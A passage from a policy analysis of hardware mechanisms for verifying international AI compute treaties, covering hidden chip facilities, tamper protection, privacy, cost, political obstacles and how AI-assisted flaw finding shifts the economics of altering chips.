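| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable if nobody hides it | 29 days | 8 years |
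| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 790 years |

Whether hidden chips are the main obstacle therefore depends on the compute limit. Two of the eight proposals would prohibit exceeding 10<sup>27</sup> operations. To break that limit, a state would need a very large hidden facility or many smaller ones working together. If the limit were 10<sup>25</sup>, a facility of 1,000 chips could break it within a year. One satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

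Existing chips could supply such facilities. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 facilities of 10,000 chips each. Most of these chips would remain useful for years after better-protected ones went on sale, so existing chips are a more urgent problem for a treaty signed soon than the design of new ones.

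However, this ranking is weak evidence that tamper protection is easy. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters and on-chip mechanisms can control monitored chips, and that cutting the power will work if these fail. They do not examine how rival states would check each other's enforcement. They also caution against concentrating research on hidden chips, because progress there may be harder.

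### Privacy, cost and politics

Poor tamper protection makes the privacy problem worse. A trustworthy chip could report a few agreed facts and keep the rest secret, but a verifier who does not trust the chip needs to see more of the building, the network traffic or the owner's code. Solving tamper protection would not remove every conflict between privacy and verification, since Ansari regards perfect privacy and perfect verification as fundamentally incompatible.

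Cost is a weaker objection for AI chips than for electronics in general. *Trusted Chips*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that giving every semiconductor a tamper-proof identity would be commercially prohibitive in most cases. It also notes that many devices, such as sensors and power semiconductors, have too little memory and computing power for security functions. Neither point applies as strongly to an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars and already contains a root of trust.

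The harder economic question is who would pay for development. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* points out that chipmakers would probably have invested more in tamper protection already if customers strongly wanted it. The essay puts the chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030 at 50%, or about 15% without government action or coordination among allied countries.

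Even if the main technical problem were solved, political objections could prevent an agreement. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because disablement would give a few chip-producing states power over everyone else's computing. This is consistent with CNAS's ranking, which covered only technical challenges.

Technical progress might still make an agreement more likely. The essay puts the chance that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty involving hardware mechanisms by 2030 at about 15%, rising to about 30% if tamper-evident hardware is available by 2029. Its author admits that these figures rest largely on intuition. The hardware may not account for the whole increase, because governments that paid for it by 2029 would probably have been more interested in a treaty from the start.

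### AI systems that find flaws

The clearest 2026 evidence relevant to chips comes from the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found using AI. These weaknesses are mathematical, so they do not show how well AI can find a gap in a mesh or a weak point in a circuit.

AI assistance mainly reduces the cost of developing an attack. If AI cut that cost from $20 million to $2 million in the earlier invented example, the owner would break even at about 110 altered chips instead of 1,100.

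This raises the profit of an owner that alters 100,000 chips by only about 1%, but it matters much more to a covert owner. The company that could hide 1,000 altered chips would now gain $16 million instead of losing $2 million. Inspections are also less effective against small schemes. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 300 perfect random inspections would have only a 28% chance of finding any of 110 altered ones.

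Physical attacks still need equipment and skilled labour for every chip, and a better plan only partly reduces this need. Software attacks do not have this limit, and an enclosure does not stop them. As AI improves, the main weakness of governable chips could therefore move from their physical protection to their code and cryptography.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verifiers do not need to make every part of the system perfectly secure, even against a state with AI-assisted hackers, because a state trying to cheat secretly risks exposure whenever it attacks. This argument is less persuasive for software attacks, which the chips' owner can perfect in private first.

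Defenders can use the same AI tools, and have the advantage before a design goes to the factory. They can search the firmware for flaws, check small circuits against their specifications and correct mistakes cheaply. After manufacture they can still update the firmware, but not the fixed start-up code or the layout of the enclosure. An attacker can keep studying those parts with each new generation of AI while the chip is in use. Designers therefore have reason to keep the unchangeable parts small and to have AI systems attack them before production.

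*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* suggests that AI could also speed up the development of tamper protection, but warns that developers might build highly dangerous AI systems before the protected chips are widely deployed. Faster design work would help only partly, because factories would still have to make the chips and data centres would have to install them.
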